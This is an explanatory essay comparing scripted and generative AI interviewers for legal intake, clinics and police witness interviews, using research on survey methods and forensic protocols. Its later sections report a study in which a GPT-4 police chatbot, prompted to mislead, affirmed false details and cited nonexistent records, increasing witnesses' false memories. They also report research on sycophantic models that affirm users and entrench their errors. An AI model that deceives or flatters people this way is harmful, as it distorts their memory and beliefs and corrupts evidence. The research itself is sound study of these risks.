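# Scripted and generative AI interviewers in law, medicine and education

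## How automated interviews are built and how they go wrong

In an automated interview, software questions a person to gather facts or evidence of ability that someone will act on. A legal aid office may use one to find out whether it can take a caller's case, a clinic may use one to collect symptoms before the doctor comes in, and a university may use one to examine a student on an essay. The interview is high-stakes when a wrong or missing answer can cause the person harm that is hard to undo, such as losing a home or not getting a correct diagnosis.

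Much of the engineering comes from programs built for simpler tasks. *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) traces the standard pattern to GUS, a travel-planning program from 1977. Such a program has a form with blank fields, or slots (departure city, date, time), and asks questions until the slots are full. A traveller will probably notice if a booking has the wrong city, but a tenant probably won't notice if her problem is put in the wrong legal category, because she would need the legal knowledge she came for.

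In each turn of an automated interview, the software asks a question, interprets the answer, replies, and records the result. To interpret an answer, the software turns the person's words into something it can act on, such as a yes, a date or a type of legal problem. The reply may be advice or the next question. The lawyer, doctor or examiner later reads the record. Designers can use a language model for any one of these stages and fixed rules for the others. An error at one stage may not be visible at the others, so the record can be wrong even when the questions on the screen are faultless.

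A tenant who types "I got kicked out of my house" could mean several things. A court may have ordered her to leave, or she may have quarrelled with her father. Her landlord may also have changed the locks while she was out, which *Illegal evictions*, an advice page from the London borough of Lambeth, lists among the acts that can make an eviction illegal. The cause affects where she should look for help. Shelter's *legal aid and free legal advice*, a guide from the English housing charity, has separate entries for eviction and family law. Vague descriptions like hers are common. *LegalBench* (2023), a set of legal reasoning tests for language models, describes people at legal intake as writing quickly and informally, and says the category someone assigns to their story helps determine which service they reach.

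### Templated systems

In a scripted system, people write and approve every sentence before the user sees it. One kind, the templated system, asks fixed questions and fills any blanks in them with the user's earlier answers. The program's state consists of the answers it has stored and the point it has reached in the interview. A branching rule uses that state to choose the next question. The program displays the question and waits for an answer, which changes the state, and the cycle repeats.

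docassemble, a tool for building guided legal interviews, works this way with a twist. The author lists the possible questions in any order and names an end goal, such as a final screen. The program tries to display that screen, finds that it lacks some piece of information, looks for the question that supplies it, and so works backwards until it reaches something as basic as the user's name. One example in docassemble's *Interview logic* turns a Pennsylvania statute on grandparents' custody claims into if/else code. Each legal condition becomes a variable, and yes/no questions fill many of them. A grandparent who fails the test sees a fixed message that begins "Sorry, you do not have standing".

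To interview a tenant who has been forced out of her home, a designer might write "Who made you leave?" with buttons for a landlord, a court officer and a family member. If she presses "landlord", the program asks whether a judge ordered it, and a "no" leads to the branch on illegal lockouts. This works well when only one answer applies. If she rents a room from her brother, both "landlord" and "family member" are correct, but she can press only one, and the program won't ask about the other.

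### Retrieval-only systems

The other kind of scripted system, the retrieval-only system, selects a stored question or answer and shows it unchanged. Poddar, Szarvas and colleagues built one at Amazon (*Deploying a Retrieval based Response Model for Task Oriented Dialogues*, 2022). They drew reply templates from past conversations and trained a neural network to rank the templates for the next reply.

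A common commercial method relies on intents, which are categories of things a user might want, each with sample phrases and a stored reply. Google Cloud's *Intent matching* describes how the software compares the user's sentence with the sample phrases and gives each intent a score from 0.0 (completely uncertain) to 1.0 (completely certain). If the highest-scoring intent reaches a threshold set by the designer, the software selects it. Otherwise, it uses a fallback, typically a stored apology with a request to rephrase.

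The threshold matters a great deal, and nobody has a principled way to set it. Oracle's *Tune Intent Resolution Before Publishing* recommends 0.70 or higher. In *FallbackClassifier threshold advice*, a post on a forum for chatbot developers, Charles complained that 0.7 excluded some of his intents, which scored around 0.6. The reply was that the right value depends on the data and remains an open research question.

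Suppose the tenant's sentence scores 0.74 for court eviction, 0.71 for illegal lockout and 0.35 for a family dispute. If the threshold is 0.80, she gets the apology. If it is 0.70, a system that shows only the best match gives her an article on answering a court summons she may never have received. Oracle's software would instead list the intents that passed, if their scores are close enough, and prompt her to choose. That is much better, though the family dispute would be missing from her list.

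Real scores can be just as close together. According to Illinois Legal Aid Online's *otis natural language processing*, one of the organization's classifiers, with a threshold of 0.6, returns six categories for "I am getting evicted from my apartment", a plainer sentence than the tenant's. The categories score between about 76 and 88 out of 100 and include eviction from a private rental, eviction from a homeless shelter and retaliatory eviction. According to the same document, the applicant then sees a short list of options based on these results.

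### Free-generation systems

In a free-generation system a language model composes the questions and replies the user sees. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, break the process into steps:

1. The software joins the system prompt (the designer's standing instructions) to the conversation so far.
2. It cuts this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers.
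3. A neural network turns those numbers into a probability for every token that could come next.
4. The software picks one token. This may be the most probable or, depending on a setting called temperature, a slightly less probable one.
5. It appends the token to the text and runs the network again, until a special token ends the reply.

A model prompted to find out what legal help the tenant needs may well produce "Who made you leave?", and if she mentions her brother, it can generate a follow-up question about him, which the buttons could not. It may also produce "Did your landlord give you written notice?", which assumes a landlord. Or it may produce an explanation of how to contest an eviction instead of a question.

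Jurafsky and Martin report that language models avoid asking clarification questions and so make wrong assumptions about what users want. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) put 1,000 questions to ten models. Of these, 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?" (there are several films). When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised the ambiguous ones, commonly 60 to 80% of the time, although many also flagged clear questions. When simply asked for an answer, the models typically gave one more than 95% of the time, and none asked for clarification on more than about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

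These tests used trivia questions, a prompt that requested an answer, and models from the generation of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, which newer ones have long since overtaken. A current model instructed to ask before advising should do much better. But the models in those tests settled by default on one reading without mentioning the others, and an interview designer has to check that a newer model doesn't do the same. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, treat this habit as a safety risk and train models to list the possible readings, each with its own answer. The tenant would then see something rather like Oracle's menu.

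### What a reviewer can read in advance

A scripted system has a finite list of sentences, so before it goes live a lawyer can read everything it is able to display except the client's own answers, which fill in the blanks. However, a sentence that is harmless on its own may be wrong for the person who reaches it, and twenty yes/no questions allow up to 2²⁰ sequences of answers, about a million.

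A scripted interviewer can vary its wording and still have a limited set of things to say. TacoBot, the system in *Bootstrapping a User-Centered Task-Oriented Dialogue System* (2022), stores several versions of its phrases and picks among them at random. A reviewer can approve every version, even though nobody can predict which one a user will see.

No one could print out and read every reply that a generative interviewer might give. The token numbers in Jurafsky and Martin's example run past 100,000, so a twenty-token reply is one of more than (10⁵)²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings. Nearly all of these are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to read.

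Setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the most probable token, doesn't solve this. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which one model received the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The responses differed because of server load. The number of requests a server handles together can change the order in which it adds numbers, which changes how the results are rounded and sometimes which token is most probable. Modified software made all 1,000 responses identical but ran more slowly. An auditor could use such software to replay an interview exactly, but still couldn't read every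 reply beforehand, because the next client will type a sentence that nobody has tried.

Unlike a retrieval-only system, a system that uses retrieval-augmented generation has a language model write a new answer from documents that the software has looked up. Oregon Law Help's *Tenant First Aid* describes such a tool, a chatbot for renters in which an OpenAI model draws only on Oregon laws. A lawyer can read all the laws in advance but not the answers, any of which may omit an exception or wrongly combine two rules. In Su and Cardie's tests, retrieved passages raised average accuracy on ambiguous questions from 46% to 55% but made the models even less likely to ask what the user meant. That trade-off may be acceptable for a search tool, but it is a problem for an interviewer, whose main task is to ask questions.

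### Mixed designs

A mixed design uses rules for some parts of the interview and a language model for others. Its risks depend on which of the four stages the model controls. If rules choose the topic of each question but the model words it, the user reads sentences that no reviewer has seen. If the model writes only the record, the client sees approved text throughout, but the lawyer works from a generated summary.

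The most cautious arrangement confines the model to interpreting what the user says. *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* (Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of this kind from Rasa, a company that makes chatbot software. The model receives the conversation and translates the user's latest message into commands from a short fixed list, such as start a task, fill a slot or hand over to a human. Ordinary code checks the commands, follows the matching branch of the script and displays a prewritten reply. In the paper's example, "I lost my wallet" could call for blocking a card or replacing one, so the list includes a Clarify command that makes the program ask which task the user wants. *Getting in the Door* (2024) describes a housing intake pilot in Missouri that also combines hand-coded rules with a language model.

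Bocklisch and colleagues argue that a malicious user can't make this system break its rules, because the model's commands can fill slots and start tasks but can't rewrite the steps. That seems right, but it doesn't protect an honest user whom the model has misread. If a locked-out tenant says "I got kicked out of my house" and the model turns that into the command to start the court eviction task, she gets the wrong questions. The model didn't write them, and a housing lawyer approved them, but for people in a different situation. She may spend the evening looking for a case number that doesn't exist. Retrieval-only systems carry the same risk, since the matching score is also a model's estimate.

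Partial remedies include checking uncertain interpretations and letting users switch topics. Jurafsky and Martin describe speech systems that use three confidence thresholds. The program rejects the least certain interpretations, asks the user to confirm the next tier outright ("Is that correct?"), repeats fairly certain ones within the next question, and accepts the most certain without checking. In Illinois Legal Aid Online's *Guided Navigation Overview*, an applicant who starts in the bankruptcy questions can move to foreclosure if their answers show that they are really trying to save a home.

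### Types of error

An omission error is a relevant fact that the interview fails to obtain or record. A commission error is something false, harmful or forbidden that the system says or records. Engineers have long had a measure that covers both, at least for the record. Jurafsky and Martin define the slot error rate as

slot error rate = (inserted + deleted + substituted slots) / (slots in the correct answer)

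An inserted slot is a commission error, a deleted slot is an omission error, and a substituted slot is both. If someone asks for an appointment with Chris at 10:30 in room Gates 104 and the program records 11:30, it has omitted the true time and added a false one. One of the three slots is wrong, so the error rate is 1/3. The rate covers only the slots on the form. If a tenant says "my landlord is my brother" and the form has no slot for that, the interview can still have an error rate of zero.

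Templated systems are the most exposed to omission errors because a template contains only the follow-up questions its author foresaw. *PLawBench* (2026), a test of language models on realistic legal work, notes that clients leave out critical facts or deliberately hide unfavourable ones, so an adviser has to draw them out with follow-up questions. A generative model can compose new follow-ups, though it may not ask any.

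The order reverses for commission errors. A free-generation system can invent a filing deadline, promise an outcome or give advice that the office has forbidden, all in text that no one has reviewed. Retrieval-only systems make a narrower version of this error when they show correct text to the wrong person.

A suggestive question introduces a detail the interviewee did not supply. For example, "Did he change the locks while you were at work?" suggests a man, a lock and a job to a tenant who mentioned none of them. Such questions can do lasting damage when the interviewee is a witness, because misleading details can enter their memory (the misinformation effect). Interviewers that generate questions freely are the most prone to this, because the model bases its next question on a likely continuation of the story, which can easily include false details. A script can also contain leading questions,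 but a reviewer can find and remove them.

Over-trust means relying on a system more than its accuracy warrants. Free-generation systems are probably the most prone to this too, because they answer fluently and address the user's own situation, but the evidence is thinner. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) found that lay people favoured legal advice from a language model even though they could tell it from a lawyer's. That preference counts as over-trust only if the advice was worse than they supposed. Systems with fixed wording can also be over-trusted. ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist by simple text substitution, was in effect a templated system. Jurafsky and Martin recall that people became so deeply involved with it that they asked its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, to leave the room while they typed.

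An approved script can still be wrong. In docassemble's custody example, a grandparent needs to meet any one of three final conditions, which the code joins with "or". If the programmer had typed "and" instead, every grandparent who met only one or two of them would have received the same mistaken refusal, and that consistency would have made the answer look more reliable. Correcting the word would fix the interview for all later users. A free-generation system's mistakes tend to vary between clients, so a check of ten transcripts can miss them. A wrong instruction in its system prompt can also mislead every client.

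Even someone who reads a script's printout carefully can miss some faults. The docassemble documentation describes an interview for injured people that checks the deadline for suing once, near the start. A user begins the day before the deadline, stops to look for medical bills, and comes back a week too late. The program has already checked the deadline, so it produces a complaint for the user to file.

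## Human interviewers with fixed and flexible wording

Survey researchers debated the use of scripts decades before language models could conduct interviews. Human interviewers asked all the questions in their experiments, so the results show the effects of a script without AI.

In a standardized interview, the interviewer reads every question exactly as written. If a respondent asks what a word means, a strict interviewer may repeat the question or reply "whatever it means to you", but may not explain. This is meant to stop interviewers from influencing the answers. In a conversational interview, the interviewer reads the same question but can then say whatever will help the respondent understand it as its designers intended.

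### Schober and Conrad's experiment

Michael Schober and Frederick Conrad published a comparison of the two methods in 1997. Professional interviewers from the US Census Bureau telephoned people in a government laboratory in Washington and asked them 12 questions from official surveys about jobs, housing and purchases. *Misunderstanding Standardized Language in Research Interviews* (Schober, Conrad and Fricker, 2004) explains that the respondents answered on behalf of fictional people, whose circumstances they read from floor plans, work descriptions and receipts. The interviewers never saw these documents. The surveys came with official definitions of their terms, so the researchers knew the correct answer to every question.

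Half of the scenarios clearly fitted the question and half did not. One question asked whether someone had bought household furniture. This is easy to answer from a receipt for an end table. It is harder from a receipt for a floor lamp, because a lamp could reasonably count as furniture but the official definition excludes it.

Conrad and Schober report in *Conversational Interviewing and Data Quality* that respondents almost always answered accurately in both kinds of interview when it was clear how a question applied to their situation. When it was unclear, they were right 28% of the time in standardized interviews and 87% of the time in conversational ones. The median standardized interview took 3.41 minutes, and the median conversational one took 11.47.

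Much of the extra time in conversational interviews was wasted. On the plain cases, Schober and colleagues counted 727 words in conversational interviews and 158 in standardized ones, yet respondents in standardized interviews still got nearly everything right. On the awkward cases, the counts were 933 and 211. So about 44% of the extra talk was about questions that didn't need it. An interviewer who knew which respondents had bought lamps could avoid much of it, but respondents often don't realise that a lamp is a problem.

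### Why the same words get different answers

Fixed wording ensures that respondents hear the same question, but they can still interpret it differently. Asked whether she has bought any furniture, someone who bought a chair can answer easily, but someone who bought a lamp has to decide whether it counts. A strict interviewer leaves that decision to her. Conrad and Schober argue that even the supposedly neutral reply of repeating the question influences her, because it implies that her own interpretation is the intended one.

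A better-written question would sometimes prevent misunderstandings. In *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey*, Conrad and Schober (2000) sorted respondents' misunderstandings by which part of the official definition they had got wrong. For moving expenses, 130 of the 139 misunderstandings involved just two parts. Respondents mostly counted their own travel costs, or the hire of a truck when the question covered only professional movers. One added sentence might prevent most of these errors. For household furniture, however, the misunderstandings involved 23 of the definition's 26 parts. A question that covered them all would be very long, and everyone would have to listen to it, even respondents who had bought something that was clearly furniture, such as a chair.

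Explaining terms only when respondents ask isn't enough either. Schober and colleagues tested three compromises between fixed and flexible wording, in which interviewers could explain only on request, had to read the official definition verbatim, or both. All three produced accuracy between the two extremes, in interviews of seven to eight minutes. Across the four groups that could get explanations, respondents asked for one on only 47% of the awkward questions. Respondents who are sure that a lamp counts as furniture, for example, have no reason to ask. A "What does this mean?" link in a templated interview probably has the same weakness.

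Conrad and Schober also built computer questionnaires that showed a definition when the respondent clicked on a highlighted term. One version offered a definition unprompted if the respondent did nothing for a while. Some respondents readily clicked for definitions. Since designers can write these definitions beforehand, a fully scripted system can do part of what the conversational interviewers did, though it will still miss people who answer quickly and wrongly.

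These interviewers rarely misled people, though critics of conversational interviewing had feared they would. In 411 of the 432 exchanges where they explained something, everything they said was accurate, although they had just spent an hour learning the definitions. Accurate explanations did not always help. In 46 awkward cases the interviewer gave only irrelevant parts of a definition, and respondents then answered correctly 33% of the time, little better than with no explanation.

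### Results from real households

The researchers had deliberately made half of the laboratory cases hard to classify. If most real purchases are as easy to classify as a chair, strict wording does little harm. To find out whether they are, Conrad and Schober had interviewers telephone 227 people at home twice, about a week apart, and ask the same ten questions each time. The first interview was standardized for everyone. The second was conversational for 109 people and standardized for the other 118.

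The researchers didn't know the true answers this time, so they used two indirect measures. Respondents changed 11.0% of their answers when the second interview was standardized and 21.8% when it was conversational. Interviewers also asked respondents who reported a purchase to list what they had bought. In the second interviews, 57% of the listed purchases fitted the official definition when the interview was standardized, against 95% when it was conversational. This difference makes it much more likely that the changed answers were corrections. One respondent said that five people lived in her home, then mentioned a sister at college, and the interviewer offered no guidance. A week later another interviewer explained that people away at school don't count, and she changed her answer to four. In a sample of the recordings, respondents in conversational interviews asked for clarification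 on only 4% of questions.

Hubbard, Conrad and Antoun (2020) found a smaller effect in a larger replication, *The Benefits of Conversational Interviewing Are Independent of Who Asks the Questions*. They repeated ten questions to 490 people in a University of Michigan survey. Respondents changed 18.3% of their answers when the repeat was conversational and 13.1% when it was standardized, and the conversational version took 3.42 minutes instead of 2.41. For factual questions alone, they changed 9.0% and 6.8% of their answers. The rest of the difference came from opinion questions, where a changed answer is weaker evidence of better understanding. For instance, interviewers defined "extremely risky" as causing an accident every time, which few people would have guessed. The overall pattern held without that question.

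Another worry is that interviewers who improvise will each collect different data. West, Conrad and colleagues (2018) found that conversational interviewing produced better responses in a national face-to-face survey, without substantial or frequent increases in the differences between interviewers (*Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?*).

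Flexible wording can also lead people to an answer. Schober and colleagues recorded 11 interviewers working as they normally did. In awkward cases, respondents were right 36% of the time overall but 79% of the time when the interviewer departed from the script. In one such case, the interviewer asked whether anyone in the household had a business, and the respondent described Harry, who had done some gardening on the side since he retired. The interviewer kept suggesting that this was not really a business until the respondent agreed. That is defensible in a survey, because the agency decides what "business" means. But a police officer has no official definition of what a witness saw, so an officer who helped in the same way would be supplying a guess.

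### The NICHD protocol

The danger is greatest when the interviewee is a child who may have been abused. The child is often the only source of evidence, and young children tend to go along with suggestive questions. Experts have long advised interviewers to begin with open questions. According to Lamb, Orbach and colleagues (2007), in *A structured forensic interview protocol improves the quality and informativeness*, even extensively trained interviewers rarely did so, though many believed they were following the advice. The researchers, working with the US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development (NICHD), therefore turned the advice into a protocol with explicit steps:

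1. The interviewer explains the task and the ground rules. The child should describe only what really happened, and may say "I don't know" or correct the interviewer.
2. The interviewer builds rapport and has the child practise by describing a recent, neutral event in detail.
3. The interviewer finds out what event the child has come to talk about, using prompts that are as open as possible and become more specific only if the child doesn't mention it.
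4. The interviewer asks the child to tell everything that happened, asks whether it happened once or more than once, and follows up on details from the child's account.
5. Only then does the interviewer ask focused questions about what is still missing.
6. The interviewer closes the interview and moves to a neutral topic.

The review *Forensic Interview Techniques in Child Sexual Abuse Cases* describes a revised version in which interviewers build rapport before explaining the ground rules, so that reluctant children feel more at ease.

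The protocol sorts questions by how much information the interviewer puts into them. The examples below apply its categories to the locked-out tenant.

| Type | What the interviewer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation | Asks for an open account | "Tell me everything that happened." |
| Cued invitation | Asks openly about something she has mentioned | "You mentioned your brother. Tell me more about that." |
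| Directive | Asks for a particular detail of something she has mentioned | "When did he lock the door?" |
| Option-posing | Raises something new for her to confirm, deny or choose | "Was there a court order?" |
| Suggestive | Assumes something she hasn't said, or signals the expected answer | "He changed the locks, didn't he?" |

An invitation makes the interviewee search her own memory, whereas an option-posing question lets her recognise an answer or just agree with one. NICHD interviewers leave option-posing questions until last because the details they introduce can contaminate everything the interviewee says afterwards. A templated interview answered by clicking buttons consists almost entirely of such questions. This matters less for an adult tenant than for a five-year-old, and applying a legal test eventually requires a yes or a no.

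Lamb and colleagues reviewed field studies from four countries. Interviewers who followed the protocol used at least three times as many open prompts as those who didn't, and about half as many option-posing and suggestive ones. Even preschoolers gave about half of their relevant details in response to free-recall prompts. Option-posing and suggestive prompts still produced around a quarter of all details. In Britain, *Use of a structured investigative protocol enhances the quality of investigative interviews* (Lamb, Sternberg and colleagues, 2009) compared the protocol with the Memorandum of Good Practice, official guidance that also recommends open questions but leaves more to the interviewer. Police interviewed 100 children, half under each. Officers using the protocol got more of their information from open invitations and less from every other type of question.

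These studies involved real investigations, in which researchers can rarely check what actually happened. Staging an event lets them check. For *The NICHD investigative interview protocol*, Brown, Lamb and colleagues (2013) interviewed 128 children aged five to seven about an event they had taken part in four to six weeks earlier. Open invitations drew out more detail than directive questions, without reducing accuracy.

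Pérez-Cano, Prieto Redín and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Field Studies*, come closest to isolating what the protocol adds. At school, 123 children each played three of 14 possible games, and about two weeks later postgraduate students interviewed them using either the NICHD protocol or the Memorandum. Both groups of students used the same scripted opening and had instructions to start with open questions. The NICHD group also learned to identify each type of prompt, to use up the open ones first, and to return to an open prompt after any focused question. Their interviews yielded more correct details, but they also had more practice with the prompts, so the rules may not explain the whole difference. Interviewers in both groups still asked option-posing questions frequently.

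### The cognitive interview

The cognitive interview, which the psychologists Ronald Fisher and Edward Geiselman developed in the 1980s, is a well-known method for interviewing adult witnesses. The interviewer tells the witness to choose what to report and in what order, and discourages her from guessing. The witness then pictures the scene again, recalls how she felt, and describes everything that comes to mind, even if it seems trivial. The interviewer may ask her to go through events in a different order. Later questions follow her account instead of a checklist.

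The National Institute of Justice's *Memory Enhancement Techniques for Interviewing Victims and Witnesses of Crime* summarizes early experiments that compared the cognitive interview with ordinary police interviewing. People watched films of simulated violent crimes, and experienced police personnel interviewed them 48 hours later. The cognitive interview produced more correct information without increasing the number of errors. In a further experiment, it made misleading questions less likely to affect the witness's report.

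Ordinary police practice is an easy standard to beat, so researchers now often compare the cognitive interview with a structured interview, which usually means a competent interview with rapport and open questions but without the special memory instructions. In *Cognitive interview conducted in-person and over-the-phone*, Sneyd and Fisher (2024) had people recall a conversation in which others planned a crime. The cognitive interview still drew out more information than the structured interview, at comparable accuracy, and worked about as well by telephone as in person. Accuracy alone can make a vague witness seem better than they are, since "some time in the evening" is harder to get wrong than "at twenty to eight". Sparacino, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Quantity, accuracy, and precision*, therefore measure precision separately when they compare cognitive and structured interviews.

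### What a protocol fixes

"Structured" means different things in these studies. A strict survey script fixes the wording and order of the questions and nearly everything the interviewer may say in between. Conversational interviewing also fixes the wording and order, but lets interviewers explain a question after reading it verbatim. Schober and Conrad were therefore testing what interviewers should do after a scripted question, and their results do not support abandoning the script. The NICHD protocol supplies wording for some parts, especially the opening, but mainly governs the order of the phases and which type of question comes next. The cognitive interview fixes a set of memory techniques and leaves most of the wording and order to the interviewer.

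Software can follow rules about question types as well as wording, and some witness-interview chatbots now do. A cued invitation is a template with one blank: "You mentioned ___. Tell me more about that." The program fills the blank with the witness's own words, and the difficult part is choosing which ones.

The same wording can be a different type of question depending on what the interviewee has already said. "When did your landlord change the locks?" is directive if the tenant has said that the landlord changed them, and suggestive if not. A lawyer who approves the question in a printout can't tell which it will be unless the branching rules guarantee what the tenant will have said by then.

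## Misleading questions from scripted and generative police chatbots

Since the 1970s, the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus has studied the misinformation effect, in which misleading details enter a witness's memory of an event. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which people watched a video of a car accident and then estimated the cars' speed. Their estimates varied with the verb in the question, such as "hit" or "contacted". In later work, a quarter of participants reported a false childhood memory of getting lost in a shopping mall, and a larger replication found 35%.

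Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues repeated a 1978 Loftus experiment online, using a car accident made in the video game Grand Theft Auto. They write in *The misinformation effect* that the effect is robust but that psychologists still debate its cause. One common explanation is that the witness remembers the misleading detail but forgets where it came from.

### The robbery experiment

Chan and colleagues, who include Loftus, put misleading questions into an automated police interview. They recruited 200 people online and gave them a cover story, so that nobody would guess that the study was about false memories. Everyone watched two and a half minutes of silent security-camera footage of an armed robbery at a shop, with no way to pause it, and then played Pac-Man for a few minutes. The researchers had a computer assign 50 people at random to each of four conditions:

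- The control group answered no questions at this stage.
- The survey group answered 25 yes/no questions on an online form.
- The pre-scripted group got the same 25 questions from what the researchers called an AI police chatbot, which waited for each answer and went on to the next question.
- The generative group also got the same 25 questions from an "AI police chatbot", but the language model GPT-4 composed a reply to each answer.

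Five of the 25 questions contained a false detail. One asked whether there was a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. The others mentioned a knife, a backpack, a brown hoodie and a tattoo. None of the five asked about the false detail itself, so a witness could answer "no" to the camera question without denying that there was a car.

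After another short break, all four groups answered 25 follow-up questions on a scale from 1 (definitely no) to 7 (definitely yes). Five of these were directly about the false details, such as "Did you see the robbers arrive by car?" The researchers counted any answer above 4 as a false memory and scored confidence in it from 0 to 3. A week later, 194 of the 200 people answered the follow-up questions again.

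| Condition | False memories, same day | False memories, a week later | Confidence, same day | Confidence, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Pre-scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% | 1.02 | 1.12 |

The percentages are shares of the five misleading items. People in the generative group reported 1.82 false memories on average, and 1.82 / 5 = 36.4%. In places the paper describes this as 36.4% of users, which is a different quantity. The share of people who reported at least one false memory must be much higher. For any count that can't go below zero,

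share with at least one ≥ mean² / (mean² + SD²)

where SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. The paper gives it as 1.24, so the share is at least 3.31 / (3.31 + 1.54), or 68%.

"False memory" is also too strong a term for some of these answers. The control group had seen none of the misleading questions and still said yes to 10.8% of the false details, presumably by guessing. A week later, that rate had nearly doubled. Chan and colleagues suggest that people had confused what they saw with later suggestions or with their own imagination. The control group may have got the false details from the follow-up questionnaire, where they first read about a car and a tattoo.

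### The significance tests

On the first day, all three groups that had answered misleading questions reported significantly more false memories than the control group. The generative group also reported more than the survey group (P = 0.012) and the pre-scripted group (P = 0.040). The survey and pre-scripted groups did not differ significantly (P = 0.594), so there is little evidence that a pre-scripted police chatbot induces more false memories than a survey with the same misleading questions.

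The comparison between the two chatbots matters most for choosing a design, but the evidence for a difference is fragile. When researchers make several comparisons, they adjust the P values to allow for chance results. The paper's results section uses a mild adjustment, Benjamini–Hochberg, but its methods section names a stricter one, Bonferroni, which would raise the P value for this comparison from 0.040 to about 0.2. Bonferroni may be too strict here, because the researchers had registered this prediction before collecting data. A week later, however, the two chatbots no longer differed significantly even with the mild adjustment (P = 0.100), and neither did the generative chatbot and the survey (P = 0.148). The gap between the chatbots had only narrowed from 9.6 percentage points to 8.4, so the study may have been too small to confirm it.

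The results for confidence are weaker still. On the first day, all three questioned groups were more confident in their false memories than the control group, but they did not differ significantly from one another (P = 0.19, 0.33 and 0.67). A week later, the generative group was significantly more confident than the pre-scripted group (P = 0.034), but not quite significantly more confident than the survey group (P = 0.054). Confidence in true memories was about the same in every group both times, so a lawyer could not have identified the misled witnesses by looking for general overconfidence.

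Chan and colleagues also tested whether some people were easier to mislead. They predicted that age, gender and education would matter, but none made a significant difference. People with less experience of chatbots reported more false memories, though so did people with more experience of AI in general. How trustworthy people found the AI made no significant difference, so being wary of the chatbot may not protect a witness much.

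### The script and the feedback

Compared with the control group, the generative chatbot raised false memories by 25.6 percentage points. The pre-scripted chatbot, which asked the same questions but gave no feedback, raised them by 16.0 points. The scripted questions therefore accounted for about five-eighths of the generative chatbot's increase, and its generated replies added the other 9.6 points.

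That script misled people even though every word was fixed in advance. But a reviewer who hadn't seen the robbery could have found all five faults by reading the script, because the questions mention a car and a tattoo before the witness does.

The researchers designed the generated replies to mislead. They prompted GPT-4 to assess each answer in up to 60 words. It was to use phrases like "in line with the evidence" if the answer was correct or agreed with one of the five false details, and phrases like "not consistent with what most people said" if the answer contradicted the supposed facts. They also encouraged the model to stress how important a detail was and to add further observations.

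When one participant said yes to the question about the camera and the car, the chatbot replied "Your answer is correct" and called the participant's attention to detail "commendable". It also repeated that the robbers had dropped off a car there and added that the camera had probably filmed it. Another participant wasn't sure that any robber had a tattoo. The chatbot replied that this "does not coincide with the records we have" and that only a few people had noticed the tattoo. That participant later reported seeing one.

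Chan and colleagues connect their results to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users regardless of the truth. Sycophancy fits the first exchange but not the second, where the chatbot cited nonexistent police records to a user who doubted there was a tattoo. A sycophantic chatbot would have agreed that there probably wasn't one. The chatbot's response was closer to an officer lying about the evidence.

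A scripted chatbot could also reinforce false details by printing "That matches our evidence" after every "yes", and Chan and colleagues cite earlier research in which confirming feedback increased false memories in witness interviews. An experiment testing whether generated feedback does more damage than scripted feedback would have to give both chatbots the same misleading feedback, in fixed words for one and in GPT-4's words for the other. GPT-4 may have been more persuasive because it could mention each participant's own answer, but the existing experiment can't separate that from the effect of being told "correct".

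The study also cannot show what happens when a language model chooses the questions. Rules fixed all 25 questions, so the "generative" chatbot was a mixed design in which the language model wrote only the replies. No group talked to a model instructed to reply neutrally, for example by acknowledging each answer without judging it. Such a model might have added nothing to the 26.8%, or it might have praised and confirmed answers without being told to. The result therefore supports a rule against evaluating a witness's answers, whether a person or a model writes the evaluation, but it is much weaker evidence against using language models as interviewers.

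### Agreement and praise

Whether a neutrally instructed model would drift depends partly on how agreeable language models are by default. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 leading models and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when users described deception or illegal behaviour. Those users wanted an opinion about their conduct, unlike a witness describing a robbery. Still, a model with this tendency could easily respond to a hesitant answer with "That's a really helpful detail".

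Agreement can mislead even a perfectly rational witness. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that the robber had a tattoo, and the chatbot says that her answer fits the evidence. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × P(reply if tattoo) / P(reply if no tattoo)

Her old odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. If she assumes that police software is four times as likely to confirm a real tattoo as an imaginary one, her new odds are 1.5 × 4 = 6, and she is now about 86% sure. But if the software confirms whatever she says, it is equally likely to confirm either, so the ratio is 1 and she should still be 60% sure. In that case her arithmetic was right, but she mistook a repetition of her own claim for independent evidence.

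*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) develops a general version of this argument and tests it on 557 people. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three had to be even. They told a chatbot their guess, and it gave them another sequence. When the sequences were random even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule. When the researchers instructed the model to produce sequences that fitted the participant's guess, 8.4% found it. With the ordinary GPT-5.1, which had no instructions about which sequences to choose, only 5.9% found it, and participants became more confident anyway. With a version instructed to flatter people, 11.8% found it, which was no worse than with the ordinary one, so one-sided examples seem to have done more harm than praise did.

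The experiment shows that a model can reinforce a mistake without being told to, although the task was a number puzzle and the participants had no memory of the answer to distort. A chatbot that responds to a witness's tentative mention of a tattoo with "Where was the tattoo?", and never checks whether she is sure, would do something similar.

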